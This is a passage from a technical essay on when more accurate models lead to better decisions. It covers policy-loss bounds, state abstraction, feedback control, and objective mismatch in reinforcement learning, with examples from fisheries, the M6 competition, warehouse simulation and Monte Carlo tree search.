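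With γ = 0.5 the limit is 2e, and with γ = 0.9 it is 18e. Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, suggests 0.99 as a representative discount factor, which gives a limit of 198e. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no policy can then earn more than 100 in total. An estimate that is never off by more than 0.5, or 0.5% of that maximum, could still lead to a loss of 99.

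A loss that large requires an unlucky pattern of errors. For example, a phone customer might pay $98 a month more than an identical plan would cost, even though switching is free at any time. The true future extra cost is zero from either plan, because the customer can always switch next month. But the customer's estimate of that cost is $50 too low for the expensive plan and $50 too high for the cheap one. With γ = 0.99, staying seems to cost 98 − 0.99 × 50 = $48.50, and switching seems to cost 0.99 × 50 = $49.50. The customer therefore stays, and repeats the mistake every month. The total loss is 98 × 100 = $9,800, just under the limit of 198 × 50 = $9,900.

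To lose that much, the customer must be wrong about both plans, in opposite directions, by the full amount, and must never learn from the bills. The extra charge must also be just small enough that the customer still chooses to stay. If it were $100, staying would seem to cost $50.50, and the customer would switch at once and lose nothing. Real errors rarely meet all these conditions, and the limit is quite likely loose, according to the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023).

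The bound is also loose because e is the largest error in any state, including states that the decision-maker never enters. Van Roy measures the effect of this for a program that merges states into groups and gives each group a single value. If the program weights all the states in a group equally, the loss per step can be as much as 4γ/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the grouping allows. With γ = 0.99, that is 396 times, and Van Roy proves that the loss comes arbitrarily close to this limit in some problems. If the program instead weights each state by how often the resulting policy visits it, the average loss per step is at most 2γ times the smallest error, or just under twice. Such weights don't always exist, because the weights and the policy depend on each other. Van Roy avoids this problem by adding a little randomness to the choice of actions, which slightly increases the loss.

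The limit is also difficult to use in practice, because calculating e requires the true values. Singh and Yee suggest running one more round of dynamic programming and measuring how much the estimates change. If no estimate changes by more than c, then e is at most c/(1 − γ), or 100c when γ = 0.99. They also warn that a policy can fail completely and still have a small discounted loss. With γ = 0.9, a prize of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth only about 0.00003 now, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

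*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, gives a limit for abstraction itself. Suppose a program merges two states only if, for every action, the values of taking that action and then behaving optimally differ by at most e. The best policy for the merged problem then loses at most

2e/(1 − γ)²

in the original. The square appears because the errors add up twice. First, merging distorts the action values in the merged model. Each value depends on later ones, so the distortion can build up to e/(1 − γ). By the 2e argument, a single choice then loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). Adding up the losses from all the choices over time divides by 1 − γ again.

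In the paper's experiments, γ was 0.95, so the limit on the loss was 800e. No policy could earn more than 20, so the limit is uninformative once e reaches 0.025. In Taxi, a task where a program picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, merging with e = 0.02 reduced the number of states without any loss, although the limit allowed a loss of 16. With slightly more merging, performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that the program earns a reward only by reaching the goal, which becomes impossible once merging removes a crucial piece of information. In a randomly generated problem with many near-optimal policies, performance declined gradually. The researchers built each abstraction by first solving the full problem, so the experiments show that good abstractions exist but not that anyone can find them with little computation.

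Some of the looseness comes from the proofs. For merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, the same paper gives a limit with (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) cites a limit for the same kind of merging with (1 − γ)² instead. With γ = 0.95, this limit is at least 20 times lower, although the abstraction and its actual loss are the same. Starre and colleagues add that the standard learning guarantees don't carry over to a program that receives only the merged states and learns the model as it acts, because its observations may not be independent. They restore the guarantees with a different statistical method.

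When the number of steps is fixed at h, no discounting is necessary. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, show that the loss is at most 2h² times the largest reward times the largest error in the transition probabilities. The limit grows with the square of h because an error can occur at any of the h steps and then affect the rewards of all the later ones. They study agents that replace most of a large system with a prediction of how it will affect them. For example, a planetary rover can predict whether a satellite will send it a route instead of modelling the satellite in full. Their limit is too hard to compute for large problems, but their estimates of the prediction error from test data correlated well with the actual loss. Such estimates may help in comparing models even when no useful guarantee is available.

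### Feedback

The limits above assume that the decision-maker keeps using the same wrong values. Many controllers instead measure the result of each action and correct for it. With this feedback, a model error that looks serious can be harmless, and a tiny one can be disastrous. *Robust Performance*, a chapter of the textbook *Feedback Systems* by Åström and Murray, illustrates both cases with pairs of simple systems.

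In the first pair, both systems respond to a constant input of 1 by rising to 100 within a few seconds. The second system differs only in having two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, and the two responses look almost identical on a graph. An engineer then adds feedback, so that the input is always the gap between a target and the present output. The first system settles close to the target within a few hundredths of a second, while the second swings back and forth more and more widely. The feedback acts within about a hundredth of a second, but the lags add up to a twentieth, so each correction arrives too late and overshoots.

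In the second pair, one system again rises to 100 and stays there, but the other grows without limit. Under the same feedback, both settle within about 1% of the target, at nearly the same speed.

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial based on these examples, compares two measures of the distance between the systems. One, a standard measure, is the largest difference between their responses at any frequency. The other, the Vinnicombe metric, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how differently two systems behave under feedback.

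| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, in engineers' notation | 100/(s + 1) and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1) |
| Without feedback | Almost identical | One settles, the other grows without limit |
| With feedback | One settles, the other is unstable | Almost identical |
| Standard distance | 4.84 | Infinite |
| Vinnicombe distance | 0.888 | 0.02 |

The standard measure ranks the pairs in the wrong order for anyone who wants to control the systems. (The textbook gives the first Vinnicombe distance as 0.98, but its formula and JuliaControl both give 0.888. Both values are far above Vinnicombe's recommended maximum of 1/3.) According to the tutorial, noisy measurements of the first pair would also make it very difficult to tell which model fits the data better. An engineer who chose between them by fit could easily pick the one without the lags and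 build an unstable controller.

The missing lags matter more when the controller reacts more strongly. If the engineer reduces the feedback to a fifth of its strength, the system with the lags becomes stable again. A model that leaves out the lags is therefore good enough for a gentle controller but dangerous for an aggressive one.

Other errors matter much less under feedback. If the first system rose to only 50 instead of 100 without feedback, its output with feedback would fall from 99% of the target to 98%. *Robust Performance* also examines a cruise control designed with a very simple model of a car. The controller is certain to remain stable if the model's error is less than 87% of its predicted response at every frequency. For rapid changes, the error can be even larger, several times the prediction, so the designer can ignore the fast behavior of the transmission. According to the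 chapter, a simple model is often sufficient if it is accurate around the crossover frequency, where the feedback loop stops amplifying signals and starts to weaken them. Systems with many resonances, which respond strongly at several high frequencies, are an exception.

### When input error is cheap and when it is costly

An input error usually costs little if:

- it affects every option equally, including any alternatives outside the model;
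- the best action is better than the next best by more than twice the largest error in value;
- the decision is about a quantity, and the value changes smoothly around the best amount;
- it concerns situations that the decision-maker rarely or never enters;
- the decision-maker can measure results and correct them, and the model is right about how quickly the system responds.

It is more likely to be costly if:

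- it makes one option look better and a close rival look worse;
- there is a threshold between the estimate and the truth, as there was for the truck;
- the same mistake recurs at every step, and the decision-maker doesn't learn from the results;
- the reward comes only on reaching a goal, and the model leaves out something necessary for getting there;
- the controller reacts strongly, and the model leaves out a delay.

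## Do more accurate models produce better decisions when this is tested?

More accurate models don't always produce better decisions, and a less accurate model can do much better. In one simulated fishery, a manager with accurate forecasts achieved 38% of the attainable utility, while a manager with much worse forecasts achieved almost all of it. But most of the evidence comes from simulations, and researchers designed several of them to show that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions.

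### Objective mismatch

An early test was in model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of its surroundings from experience and uses it to choose actions that earn reward. Programmers usually train the model only to predict the next state, although the real goal is reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" for this difference. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated two-legged runner. They then compared the reward each model led to with its likelihood score, which measures how probable the model had rated the transitions that occurred.

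Whether higher-scoring models led to more reward depended on the data used to score them. Models that scored higher on recordings of expert performance tended to lead to more reward, but there was no clear trend between reward and scores on data covering the whole state space. This makes sense if a good controller never enters many of those states.

Lambert and colleagues also searched for small changes to one good model of the cart that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A model can therefore become slightly more accurate and much worse for control, although the researchers found this case by deliberately searching for it.

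### The forecast trap

Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a manager who must set fixed fishing levels for striped bass and river herring. The manager also wants to protect cormorants, which, like the bass, eat herring. Half of the manager's utility comes from conserving cormorants and a quarter from each harvest. The simulation contains five species, including three competing kinds of herring, but the manager can count only the bass and cormorants.

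The manager has two models, both of which merge the three kinds of herring into one. The accurate model keeps the basic food web. It correctly forecast bass and cormorant numbers far into the future, but the policy that looked best in it led both species to decline steadily and achieved only 38% of the attainable utility. The inaccurate model leaves out that bass eat herring. Its forecasts were far too high for bass and too low for cormorants, yet the policy that looked best in it was almost optimal.

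A second simulation, with only one species, makes the reason easier to see. The manager sets a catch limit each year to maximize the long-run harvest. If future harvests count as much as present ones, the best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the surplus. The manager therefore needs to know that size, but not how fast the stock grows there.

For example, suppose a fish stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes, by 100 tonnes a year, and grows by 84 tonnes a year at 300 tonnes. One model correctly puts the peak at 500 tonnes but predicts growth of 200 tonnes a year there. A manager who uses it to hold the stock at that size and catch the yearly growth gets 100 tonnes a year, half of what the model predicted. Another model correctly predicts growth of 84 tonnes a year at 300 tonnes but wrongly puts the peak there, so a manager who uses it catches only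 the predicted 84 tonnes a year.

The manager with the smaller catch has no reason to suspect a mistake. In Boettiger's simulation, too, the stocks and harvests kept matching the predictions of the model with the wrong peak. That model made much better forecasts but led to smaller stocks and lower profits, and the manager never let the stock get large enough to see it grow faster. Boettiger calls this a forecast trap. One way out is to try a policy that is not optimal under any of the models, such as a lower catch limit, though Boettiger warns that such experiments are not always a good idea.

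Learning from the data made the outcome worse. In another version, the manager began 99% confident in the model with the right peak and updated that confidence by comparing forecasts with observations. After one round, the manager was almost certain that the other model was correct and began to overfish. Boettiger calculates that the manager earned 58% less than by using the model with the right peak throughout. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32%.

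Those figures depend heavily on the manager's initial confidence in each model. Boettiger knew which model led to the best policy and started the manager 99% confident in it, so a manager who ignored the data was already doing almost the right thing. A manager who began 99% confident in the other model would have overfished with or without learning. The candidates also didn't include the true model. Boettiger says that including it would have solved the problem, given enough data, but that real managers never have the true model. The simulations show that learning can do harm when every candidate is wrong, but Boettiger acknowledges that they can't establish how common the trap is in real fisheries.

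### The same total error in different places

The fishery models differ in many ways at once. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, ran a more controlled test, where they could keep the total error fixed and change only where it fell. A program moves around an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall. It has to fetch a key, open the door in the wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter: the program's position (two), the key's position (two), whether the program is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe colors and wandering objects that don't affect the task.

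The researchers made 48 models by adding random noise to the true rules' predictions, combining eight levels of noise on the relevant numbers with six on the irrelevant ones. They also included seven neural networks that had learned the rules from data. For each model, they measured the total error (the average squared error over all twelve numbers) and the error in the six relevant numbers alone. This second measure is broader than decision-relevant error as defined earlier, because it includes errors too small to change any choice, such as slight noise in positions, which the planner rounded to the nearest square.

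Across the 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises, and 0 would mean no overall tendency. Two models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with most of its noise on relevant numbers succeeded 37% of the time, while the one with noise only on irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, the same as a model with no added noise.

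Some of this follows from the design. The planner used only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not affect its choices, and Wang and colleagues accept that this part is true by definition. The weak correlation between total error and success also depends on how much noise they added to the irrelevant numbers. Among the eight models without this noise, success never rose as total error increased. Total error is a good guide to success only when models make similar kinds of errors.

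Wang and colleagues then kept the environment the same but changed the task. There were now two possible goals, and one of the colors showed which was safe and which was a hazard. They compared a model with noise on that color to a model with noise on another number that was still irrelevant. The model with the noisy color had a slightly lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Both models had succeeded 97% of the time on the original task, but on the new one the model with the noisy color succeeded only 82% of the time, while the other still succeeded 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the ranking, although the two models had tied on the original task.

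The neural networks are closer to what people use in practice, because nobody chose where their errors would fall. A separate network was trained on 12,000 random moves, in which the program rarely picked up the key. After a pickup, this network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the planner treated anything below 0.5 as "no". The planner therefore found no way to open the door and never reached the goal. The network's total error was about the same as that of models that succeeded 97% of the time, because pickups are so rare that errors on them barely affect the average.

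Training a network on only the relevant numbers, an obvious remedy, failed almost completely. The table compares five of the seven networks.

| Training | Success | Total error | Error in relevant numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Extra weight on all relevant numbers | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |
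| Standard, with less data | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |

The network trained only on relevant numbers had the lowest error by both measures and the worst success rate. Wang and colleagues say this happened because its predictions drifted into states unlike anything in its training data. The network with by far the largest errors did almost as well as the best ones. Across all seven networks, both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do slightly better. Seven networks are too few to conclude much from that, but the result does show that the −0.84 correlation comes almost entirely from the models with artificial noise.

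Using the measure also requires knowing which numbers matter. When the researchers estimated this from data, they gave about 40% of the weight to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Counting just one irrelevant color as relevant weakened the correlation among the 48 artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Errors that every option shares

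Two more studies from late 2026 tested latent world models, which are neural networks that turn camera images into lists of numbers and predict how those numbers will change after an action. A planning program uses the model to predict where each of hundreds of action sequences will lead, then chooses the one predicted to end closest to an image of the goal. The tasks include pushing a block into position, moving a cube and steering a simulated arm.

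Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the prediction error into a part that all the candidate actions share and a part that differs between them. For example, if the errors for three actions are 9, 10 and 11, the average squared error is about 100.7. The shared error of 10 accounts for 100 of that, and the differences account for the other 0.7.

These errors are in where each action leads, so even an error shared by all the actions can change their ranking, which would not happen if the shared error were in their values. Suppose the goal is to have a block at 0, and one action would put it at 1 and another at −2. If the model adds 2 to both predictions, they become 3 and 0, and the worse action appears to reach the goal exactly.

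Min and colleagues used a simulator to run 300 candidate sequences from each of 256 starting positions per task. They then used the real outcomes to correct either the shared error or the differences, and checked which correction led to better choices. They tested four kinds of model on four tasks, for 16 combinations. The shared error was clearly larger in 14 of them. In six of those 14, correcting the differences produced both a better ranking of the candidates and a better top 30, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16.

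A separate test with a fifth kind of model gave the opposite result. When the program carried out an average of the best-looking sequences, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. The corrections use real outcomes, which no planner has in advance, so they help diagnose a model but can't repair it. In 72 training runs, the researchers tried to get similar benefits. Some runs improved the predicted differences between actions, but the researchers could not confirm any additional improvement in planning success.

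In a more extreme example from the same paper, removing a safeguard from one model's training made it represent all images in nearly the same way. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000 because such similar representations are very easy to predict, but the model succeeded less often on every task. Prediction error is therefore a risky way to compare models that learn their own representations of the world.

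In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether plans improve when ordinary training makes a model more accurate. They continued training six combinations of model and task in three ways each, giving 18 cases. For each starting position, they saved 128 candidate sequences so that every version of a model chose among the same options, and ran them all in the simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, by up to 23%, but the choices improved significantly in only seven.

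The error fell by 23% in two of the cases, one with the block and one with the cube. For the block, training closed half the gap between the original model's choices and those the program would have made if it had known the real outcomes. For the cube, training changed 80% of the choices but made only 13% better and 16% worse, and the rest turned out about as well as before.

To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues shift and rescale the model's estimated costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible, as with Model B earlier, and measure the remaining error. By the 2e argument, the loss in true cost is at most twice the largest remaining error. Training reduced the remaining error by 19% for the block but only 3% for the cube. Across the 18 cases, the reduction in remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices on a new set of starting positions, compared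 with 0.61 for the reduction in ordinary prediction error.

A correlation of 0.61 is still substantial, and the count of seven in 18 probably understates how useful accuracy is, because it includes only statistically significant improvements and small ones can easily miss that threshold. On the new starting positions, choices improved on average in 16 of the 18 cases, although many of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. In the other two cases, which both involved the cube, training had reduced the prediction error by only 1%.

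Better choices also didn't always lead to more success when the program could replan as it went. In the most successful block case, training closed 57% of the gap on the new positions, but the success rate didn't meaningfully change (91% before, 90% after). Replanning gives a program chances to recover from a poor choice, and success rates on most tasks were already too close to their maximum to improve much.

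### Forecasts and investments

The M6 competition tested the same question with real share prices instead of simulations. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, report on 163 teams that competed for a year from March 2022. Every four weeks, teams could submit forecasts for 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, and a portfolio of investments in them. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. The organizers scored the portfolios by return relative to risk.

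Among the 138 teams that made their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting score and investment score was practically zero (0.04). It was 0.7 among the best 20% of teams, but the organizers had picked those teams by their combined rank in both contests, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

The near-zero correlation doesn't show that accurate forecasts are useless to investors. The organizers offered separate prizes for forecasting and investing, so a team could concentrate on one and neglect the other. The portfolios followed the forecasts only loosely, and 39 teams submitted entries at the start and never updated them. The teams also showed little forecasting skill. Only 38 of the 163 beat a forecast that gave every asset an equal chance of landing in each fifth, and none beat it by more than 2.5%.

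Luck matters too. Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, found that most competitors did not significantly outperform randomly chosen portfolios, apart from those that only bet on prices falling. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) adds that the competition's format may have encouraged teams to aim for something other than the best return for the risk. A team that needs an exceptional result to win a prize may prefer a gamble to a sound portfolio.

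Makridakis and colleagues found a much clearer connection when they instead measured each set of forecasts by how well it ranked the 100 assets. They divided the submissions into five groups. They also used a computer program to build new portfolios that followed the forecasts closely and accounted for risk.

| How well the forecasts matched the actual order (median correlation) | Median return, teams' own portfolios | Median return, rebuilt portfolios |
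|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −12.4% | −20.9% |
| −0.08 | −5.2% | −7.9% |
| 0.00 | 2.5% | −0.1% |
| 0.08 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.22 | 16.5% | 25.4% |

The official forecasting score penalizes overconfidence as well as bad ordering. A team that placed each asset in a single fifth of the ranking with certainty would score worse than the equal-chances forecast unless its guesses were off by less than 0.8 places on average. Such a team could score worse than equal chances and still put the assets in a profitable order. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results. The order of the assets is closer to what an investor needs to know, much as the fishery manager needed the location of the peak.

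The rebuilt portfolios did better than the teams' own when the forecasts were good and worse when they were bad, so teams with bad forecasts were better off not following them closely. But the organizers formed the groups after seeing the results, so the top group includes lucky forecasts as well as skillful ones. The table shows that following good forecasts improved results, but not that anyone could have identified those forecasts in advance.

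### How common is it?

None of these studies measures how often the more accurate model leads to the worse decision. Lambert et al. searched for their most striking example, and Wang et al. and Boettiger constructed theirs. Min et al. and Lu et al. tested existing models, which makes their results more representative, but they covered only a few simulated tasks.

We can't get the missing figure from the research literature either. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers, but included only those that proposed a way to deal with objective mismatch. They call the relationship between learning a model and choosing actions "highly nuanced" and mention research in which performance improved less and less as accuracy increased. In that case, the more accurate model still leads to better decisions,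 but the improvement may not be worth the effort.

To measure how often more accurate models produce better decisions, researchers would need a representative sample of the models people use and would need to know how well the rejected options would have turned out. In a simulator, they can find this out by running every option. With share prices they can come close, because they can calculate what a different small portfolio would have earned. But they can't rerun a real fishery's history with a different catch limit.

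The experiments also provide little evidence on whether a simplified model can beat a perfect one. Both of Boettiger's fishery models were simplified, and in the grid, the model with no added noise tied for first. The planners in those two studies had enough time to use the perfect model well, so there was no solution error to offset its accuracy.

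## When does a full solution to a simplified model beat a rough solution to an accurate one?

A company must choose between two warehouse layouts. Layout A would handle 2 more orders an hour than Layout B, but the company doesn't know this and has two simulators it can use to find out. The accurate one follows every worker and forklift and takes 100 units of computing time per run. The simplified one treats all workers as identical and takes 1 unit. With either simulator, results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 orders an hour, so a single run is very weak evidence of a difference of 2.

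On average, the faithful simulator estimates the gap between the two layouts correctly, while the simplified one underestimates it. Across many decisions like this, the simplified simulator shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.5 in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, it turns the gap into −0.5, so the worse layout looks better.

Suppose the company splits 1,000 units evenly between the two layouts, which is enough for five faithful runs of each. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of 10√(2/n), which is 6.3 when n is 5. The true gap between the layouts is only about a third of that, so the company picks the better one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

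The same budget allows 500 simplified runs per layout, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.63. The company then chooses correctly 99% of the time when the simulated gap is 1.5 and 21% when it is −0.5. Overall, it chooses correctly about 91% of the time (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 21%).

| Budget in units | Faithful runs per layout | Correct choices | Simplified runs per layout | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
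| 200 | 1 | 56% | 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 62% | 500 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 76% | 2,500 | 90% |
| 16,400 | 82 | 90% | 8,200 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 250 | 99% | 25,000 | 90% |

The accurate simulator overtakes the simplified one at about 16,400 units of computing. The simplified simulator does best at about 1,300 units, when the company is right 91.5% of the time. Its success rate then falls slightly toward 90%, because it ranks the options wrongly in some cases. In those cases, a company that makes only a few runs sometimes picks the right option by chance, while one that keeps computing becomes certain of the wrong answer.

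Each wrong choice loses 2 orders an hour, so the abstraction loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 orders an hour on average, and more computing can't remove that loss. At 1,000 units, the faithful simulator has an average solution error of 0.75, which makes it a much worse choice. At 50,000 units, its solution error is below 0.03.

Reducing the gap from 2 to 1.5 hardly matters. If the simplified simulator always showed a gap of 1.5, it would do better than the faithful one at every budget, because 100 times as many runs more than make up for the slightly smaller gap. It falls behind at larger budgets because it reverses some decisions. If it reversed three in ten, the faithful simulator would overtake it at a budget of about 3,500 units instead of 16,400.

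To be the better choice, the simplified simulator also has to use less than about 42 units per run. The company has 1,000 units in total and needs about 12 simplified runs per layout to do as well as it would with five faithful ones. A simulator that reversed a tenth of the decisions and used half as many units per run would do slightly worse than the faithful one.

### Merging states in a search tree

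Researchers have tested this trade-off in Monte Carlo tree search, a form of tree search common in game-playing programs. The program records the average reward that followed each action in its simulations. In UCT, the best-known version, the program chooses which action to simulate next by the highest value of

Q + C√(log N / n).

Q is the average reward so far after that action, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, and n is the number of those that tried the action. The second term favors actions the program has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly. When time runs out, the program takes the action with the highest average.

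The search tree grows quickly when actions have random outcomes. With two actions, 50 possible outcomes for each, and a depth of three moves, it has (2 × 50)³ = 1,000,000 final branches. If the program sorts the outcomes of each action into two groups, the number falls to (2 × 2)³ = 64. The states in a group share their statistics, so every simulation that reaches one of them adds evidence about all of them.

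Jiang, Singh and Lewis (2014), in *Improving UCT Planning via Approximate Homomorphisms*, first tried a lossless abstraction, which drops only details that don't affect the decision. A program had to cross a 10 × 10 grid with the smallest total penalty while another object wandered around without affecting anything. Leaving the object out of the model merged states that differed only in the object's position. This helped at all four settings, from 20 to 500 simulations per move, but only slightly at both ends of the range. The program seldom tried anything twice with very few simulations, even after the merging, and it played almost perfectly with 500, whether or not the model included the object.

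They then tested lossy abstractions in a similar grid, where a shifting wind changed the cost of each move. The program merged two states if every action gave them similar immediate rewards and similar chances of reaching each group of next states. The researchers varied how similar the states had to be, which made the groups coarser or finer, and repeated the test at ten budgets from 50 to 2,000 simulations. Coarser groups did better at small budgets, but their advantage shrank as the budget grew, and finer groups did better at the largest budgets.

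This is the same switch as in the warehouse example, but here the abstractions had an advantage because the program built its groups from an exact description of the possible futures, and that work didn't count against the budget. A practical version, which built its groups from simulations it had already run, achieved about half of the improvement at 50 and 100 simulations.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the practical version on the board game Othello. Their program played black against standard UCT with the same number of simulations. The table gives the percentage of games it won, with a standard error of about one point.

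| Difference in reward allowed when merging | 1,000 simulations each | 5,000 simulations each |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| 0 | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| 0.2 | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.0% | 46.6% |

A little merging helped at both budgets. But the coarsest groups hurt the program with 1,000 simulations and seem to have helped it with 5,000, the opposite of what happened in the windy grid. This may be because the program learned its groups from its own simulations, so a smaller budget also gave it less evidence about which positions were alike. A coarse abstraction suits a small budget only if the program can find a decent one within that budget.

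Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss, but it applies only above a number of simulations that grows at least exponentially with search depth. It therefore does not cover the small budgets at which merging helped most.

A much cruder abstraction worked in a version of blackjack where players draw cards up to a total of 32 instead of 21. Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich (2014), in *State Aggregation in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gave UCT four ways to describe a hand:

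- the exact cards, including their suits;
- the numerical value of the hand, which loses nothing that matters;
- a grouping by whether the best action was to draw or to stop;
- the same grouping after the researchers had switched the best action for 30% of the states.

They tested budgets from 16 to 4,096 simulations and averaged the results over 100,000 games. With the same number of simulations, the coarser descriptions did better. Even the last one, which put 30% of states in the wrong group, did better than the exact values. The researchers built both groupings by first working out the best way to play, so this method wouldn't save a program any work. But the experiment does separate accuracy from size, and here making the model smaller helped more than keeping it correct.

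The same paper gives a theorem that helps explain why grouping states by their best action works. Suppose each group has one action whose value is within p of the best action's value in every state in that group. If UCT searches the merged tree to depth d and runs for long enough, it loses at most 2dp. This bound doesn't depend on how much the values of the states in a group differ. For example, a blackjack hand that will almost certainly win and one that will probably lose can be grouped without loss if the player should stop drawing in both cases. Merging them creates a large input error, but that error doesn't affect the decision.

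That result depends on the structure of a search tree, which keeps states separate if different actions led to them. In other planning methods, a program that merges states only because they have the same best action can choose the wrong action in an earlier state.

### Starting coarse and adding detail

The warehouse company used one simulator from start to finish, but a search program can begin with merged states and separate them later. *Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (Schmöcker, Kampmann and Dockhorn, 2025) gives an example with four actions, in which Action 4 is the best and Action 3 the second best. A program that merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 will quickly identify the second pair as better, but it can never distinguish Action 3 from Action 4 because they share a single average. The program would do best to use the merged model until it has ruled out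 the first pair, and then drop the merged model.

*Elastic Monte Carlo Tree Search with State Abstraction for Strategy Game Playing* (Xu, Hurtado-Grueso and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in a game where two armies try to kill each other's king. A player can have up to about 10¹⁴ combinations of moves in one turn. The paper's program merged similar states for part of each search, then split the groups and continued with the original states. Its opponent never merged states, and both programs could simulate 30,000 moves for each decision. The table shows the percentage of games the merging program won minus the percentage it lost. The remaining games were draws.

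| Share of the search that used merged states | 4 units per army | 7 units per army | 10 units per army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.4 | +6.4 | +10.2 |
| 25% | +9.6 | +7.2 | +8.8 |
| 50% | +12.2 | +15.2 | +21.5 |
| 75% | +13.6 | +13.6 | +9.0 |
| 100% | −6.0 | −8.4 | −4.4 |

The first row isn't zero because the researchers tuned the two programs' other settings separately, so the effect of merging is the difference from that row. Merging for half of the search added 9 to 11 points. Merging until the end subtracted 7 to 15 points, because the program then had to choose more or less at random among actions that led to the same group.

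A follow-up paper, *Strategy Game-Playing with Size-Constrained State Abstraction* (2024), limits how many states a program can group together. With that limit, the program no longer needed to drop the abstraction, and it outperformed the earlier methods.

Schmöcker and colleagues tried the same timed drop on 13 standard planning problems that involve chance, and got a very different result. In their main test, it didn't significantly improve the best score on any problem and usually lowered it. On one problem, Cooperative Recon, the program scored 6.7 without merging and 14.2 with merging throughout. Dropping the merging after 25%, 50% and 75% of the search gave scores of 7.4, 9.4 and 12.0. The most successful abstractions on these problems were almost lossless, so the program had little to gain by dropping them.

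For each action, their own method keeps two averages, one for the action and one for its group. It starts with the group's average and switches to the action's own once that is very likely to be closer to the true value. In the main test, the method did about as well as merging throughout. When the researchers reduced the noise by averaging ten simulations at a time, it improved the best score on three problems.

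They also tested this method with deliberately bad abstractions. On SysAdmin, another of the problems, the program scored 230 when it kept a very coarse abstraction and as much as 337 when it could drop the abstraction action by action. Being able to drop the bad abstraction limited the damage, but the program still did better with no merging at all, scoring 364.

Another approach is to add detail gradually. Hostetler and colleagues (2017) tested a program that starts with very coarse groups and keeps splitting them as the search continues. Across 12 problems, gradual splitting did better than a fixed abstraction, though even highly inaccurate fixed abstractions often did better than none. Gradual splitting suits a program that may have to stop at any moment, because it produces a reasonable answer early and then improves it.

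Most of these tests give each method the same number of simulations, which slightly favors abstraction because the time spent finding groups of states to merge isn't counted. That extra time was small in the king game, where a decision took 685 milliseconds with merging and 667 without. It was larger in Earth Observation, one of the 13 problems in the 2025 paper. A program that kept looking for states to merge took 185 milliseconds per decision, while one that stopped looking once it had found almost none took 127 and scored the same. Counting simulations is reasonable when running the simulator takes most of the time, as it often does with detailed simulators. Otherwise, it is fairer to compare the methods by time.

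### Slow simulators and expensive thinking

Engineers often train a robot's controller in a simulator before using it on a real robot, and a more realistic simulator can produce a worse controller. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of realism on robots that navigate by camera, using three kinds of robot and two simulators. Controllers trained with more realistic physics performed poorly, and a simple model of the robot's motion, based on real-world measurements, gave better results.

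They give two reasons. Detailed simulation was so slow that the controllers couldn't get enough practice, which is the same problem as having only five faithful runs per layout. The controllers also learned to rely on details of the simulated physics that were wrong, which a faster computer wouldn't fix. The experiment is good evidence that a simpler simulator can lead to better decisions, but it doesn't compare a simplified model with an accurate one, because the more detailed simulator also had errors.

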